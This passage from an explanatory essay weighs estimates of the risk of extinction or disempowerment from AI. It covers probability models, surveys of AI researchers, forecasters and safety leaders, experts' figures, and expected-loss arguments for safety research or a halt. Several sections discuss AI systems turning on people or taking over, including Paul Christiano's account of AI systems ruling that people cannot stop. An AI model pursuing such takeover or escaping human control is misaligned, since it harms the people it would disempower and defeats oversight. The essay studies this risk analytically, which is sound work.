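But Cohen's method has its own bias, because any way of surviving that he didn't think of counts as death. Carlsmith's method has the opposite bias, since his estimate of the risk leaves out any way of dying that he didn't think of. Each author has to describe one outcome in detail, and that outcome tends to get the lower probability.

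Cohen's estimate for the ban also depends heavily on how correlated the events are. He set 13 conditions for a worldwide ban. Twelve concern countries or blocs. For example, he gave a 60% chance that the US passes a suitable law and a 75% chance that China does. The last is that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber retires or finds nowhere he wants to live that would let him do the work. If the 13 conditions were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be about one in 1,000. Cohen put it at 30%, hoping that they would be highly correlated, and then allowed for failures of enforcement.

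Unlike Carlsmith, Cohen also took AGI for granted and set no deadline for the catastrophe. If Carlsmith had taken his first premise for granted, his 5% would have become about 8%, still far below 39%. Most of the remaining gap comes from their disagreement about how likely a very capable machine is to turn on people.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne offered a simpler list of four "survival stories" in 2025. Humanity survives if a scientific barrier keeps AI from becoming extremely powerful, if people ban the research, if powerful AI's goals lead it to spare us, or if people can reliably detect and disable any systems that wouldn't spare us. A catastrophe requires all four stories to fail. If each has a 50% chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁴,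 or about 66%.

To believe the risk is tiny, then, you need a lot of confidence in at least one story or a fair amount in several. But fierce competition between companies could defeat a ban and also leave little time for alignment and monitoring. If a ban fails for that reason, the later stories become less likely too.

### Asking the people who build it

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They randomly gave each person one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

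| What might cause it | People asked | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the people asked about losing control gave higher answers, probably because the wording described a specific scenario they could picture.

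The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If 90 people say 1% and ten say 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. Readers need both figures to see that some respondents are very worried and that they are a small minority.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking the question this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Katja Grace, who led the survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid participants $50 to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts. About 15% of those invited answered. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. That is good evidence that worried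 activists didn't produce the result, but many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject.

Grace also discusses an experiment with much more worrying results. Other researchers told people about some unlikely events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". People's estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of nearly a million. That would turn 5% into one in 20 million. Grace doubts that this explains her survey's results, since someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She also knows of only one time that researchers have seen the effect.

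### Forecasters, safety specialists and a Harvard audience

A 2022 tournament brought together specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The participants, 169 by Longterm Wiki's count, debated and earned rewards for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. According to Longterm Wiki, the specialists put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, the superforecasters put it at 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

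The superforecasters' track records deserve some weight, but they come from questions whose answers became known fairly soon, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. The specialists know more about the machines, but people who expect disaster are also more likely to specialize in studying it.

Those answers are more than four years old. The newest large panel appears in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It asked about AI killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which is a much lower bar than extinction. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI improves up to 2030:

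| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Slow" means AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" means it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. A general learner that had finished learning would belong in the rapid column.

Safety specialists give higher figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers given in February 2026 by 59 people who had attended a private summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10% and thought most of the danger lay in disempowerment. The organisers acknowledge that most people who attend such a summit already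 think the risk deserves their attention.

Self-selection can be even stronger among people who attend an event on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the researchers' question to the audience at one such event at Harvard. Before it began, their median answer was between 40% and 60%. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space.

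*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the question that researchers had been asked. The models' answers add little independent evidence because they learned from human writing, including articles about these surveys.

All of these groups answered questions about a risk that somebody else had chosen. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in summer 2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, against 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. But it doesn't contradict the earlier survey, because a researcher could think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud,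 which is happening now.

### From effectively zero to 99%

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth, as people are today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

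Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, hosted the lectures. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton said superintelligence was closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is sceptical. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he warns against treating particular successes as proof that general intelligence has begun to accelerate by itself. He also collects some of the higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives a range from effectively zero, for Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist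 Roman Yampolskiy. Steven Pinker, who still calls most doom scenarios preposterous, is close to LeCun's position.

Waiting won't settle most of these disagreements. Suppose you think Christiano's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be the right probability of a takeover next year. If the year passes without one, the probability that Christiano was right falls only from 50% to about 47%, because a year without a takeover was likely under either estimate. If a takeover does happen, people may be unable to learn from it.

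So none of these numbers measures risk the way accident records measure the risk of flying. Experts' estimates range from zero to 99%, so they can't all be close to the truth, and AI Impacts concedes that individual forecasts must be fairly inaccurate on average. Still, the surveys show that some people who work on AI take the danger seriously, which people used to deny. Grace's other defence is that every policy on AI already relies on somebody's guess about the future, so it is better to state the guess openly.

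### Eighty-two million expected deaths

A threat can be serious without being likely. If there is a 1% chance of losing all 8.2 billion people alive, the expected loss is

0.01 × 8,200,000,000 = 82,000,000 lives,

roughly as many as died in the Second World War. This counts nobody who would have been born later. It also assumes that everybody dies. If the 1% is the chance of a takeover and, as Ryan Greenblatt guessed, about half of people would die as a result, the figure is about 41 million, plus whatever the survivors lose by being disempowered.

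The weakness of this calculation is that the 1% is a guess, and multiplying it by a very large number doesn't make it any better. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% would make the expected loss anything from 82 million to 3.3 billion, and a sceptic's estimate of one in a million would make it 8,200. Thorstad points out that governments have held a summit on the danger and that a single institute received over $600 million to work on it. He thinks concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the leading ones fall short.

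But uncertainty about the probability isn't a reason to treat it as zero. If you think 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, you should act as if the chance were their average, 5.05%, nearly all of which comes from the higher figure. Thorstad could fairly reply that the 10% needs to be justified, and that it shouldn't get half the weight if it comes only from the wording of a survey question.

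Another objection is that this reasoning would justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger tells you that a program on your laptop has a one-in-a-trillion chance of wiping out a future civilisation of 10²⁰ people. The expected loss is 100 million lives, more than in the calculation above, but it would be silly to smash the laptop. At such tiny probabilities, you also can't tell whether smashing it would do more good than harm, since the program might be just as likely to save that civilisation.

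That objection is strong against anyone who admits the chance is tiny and relies on enormous future populations to make up for it. It is much weaker if the chance is 1% and the loss counts only people now alive. Homeowners reasonably insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year.

### Worth preparing for and worth stopping for

How likely a threat must be to count as serious depends on what you propose to do about it. Suppose that spending $10 billion on safety research and monitoring would lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. That would save 820,000 lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each. US government departments value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the spending would be worthwhile even if it achieved only a hundredth as much. Someone who thinks the total risk is 0.1% could accept this argument, provided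 the research would work.

Michael Vermeer of RAND argues in Scientific American that safety research makes sense even for people who don't believe in the extinction risk, because it also reduces smaller harms that are more certain to happen. But he opposes shutting down AI development, because he thinks people care a great deal about its benefits and a shutdown would make sense only if they didn't.

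Those benefits could include lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would cost about 6 million lives. A one-year halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to save as many:

6,000,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.0007.

The calculation depends on how much a halt would reduce the risk, so that bar may be harder to clear than it looks, even if the total risk is 10%. If companies waited out the year and then built the same machine in the same way, the halt would only postpone the danger. A halt that bound only the more careful companies could even increase it. But if researchers used the year to learn how to check a learner's goals, the halt might reduce the risk by far more than 0.07 points.

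*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that a halt would have to cover every relevant company and government. Cohen gave such a halt only a 20% chance of happening and working, using figures he considered generous. Christiano wants a more limited halt. According to Constantin, he said of the AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

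Many researchers want more emphasis on safety research without favoring slower AI progress. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority than it had. But only 35% said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress.
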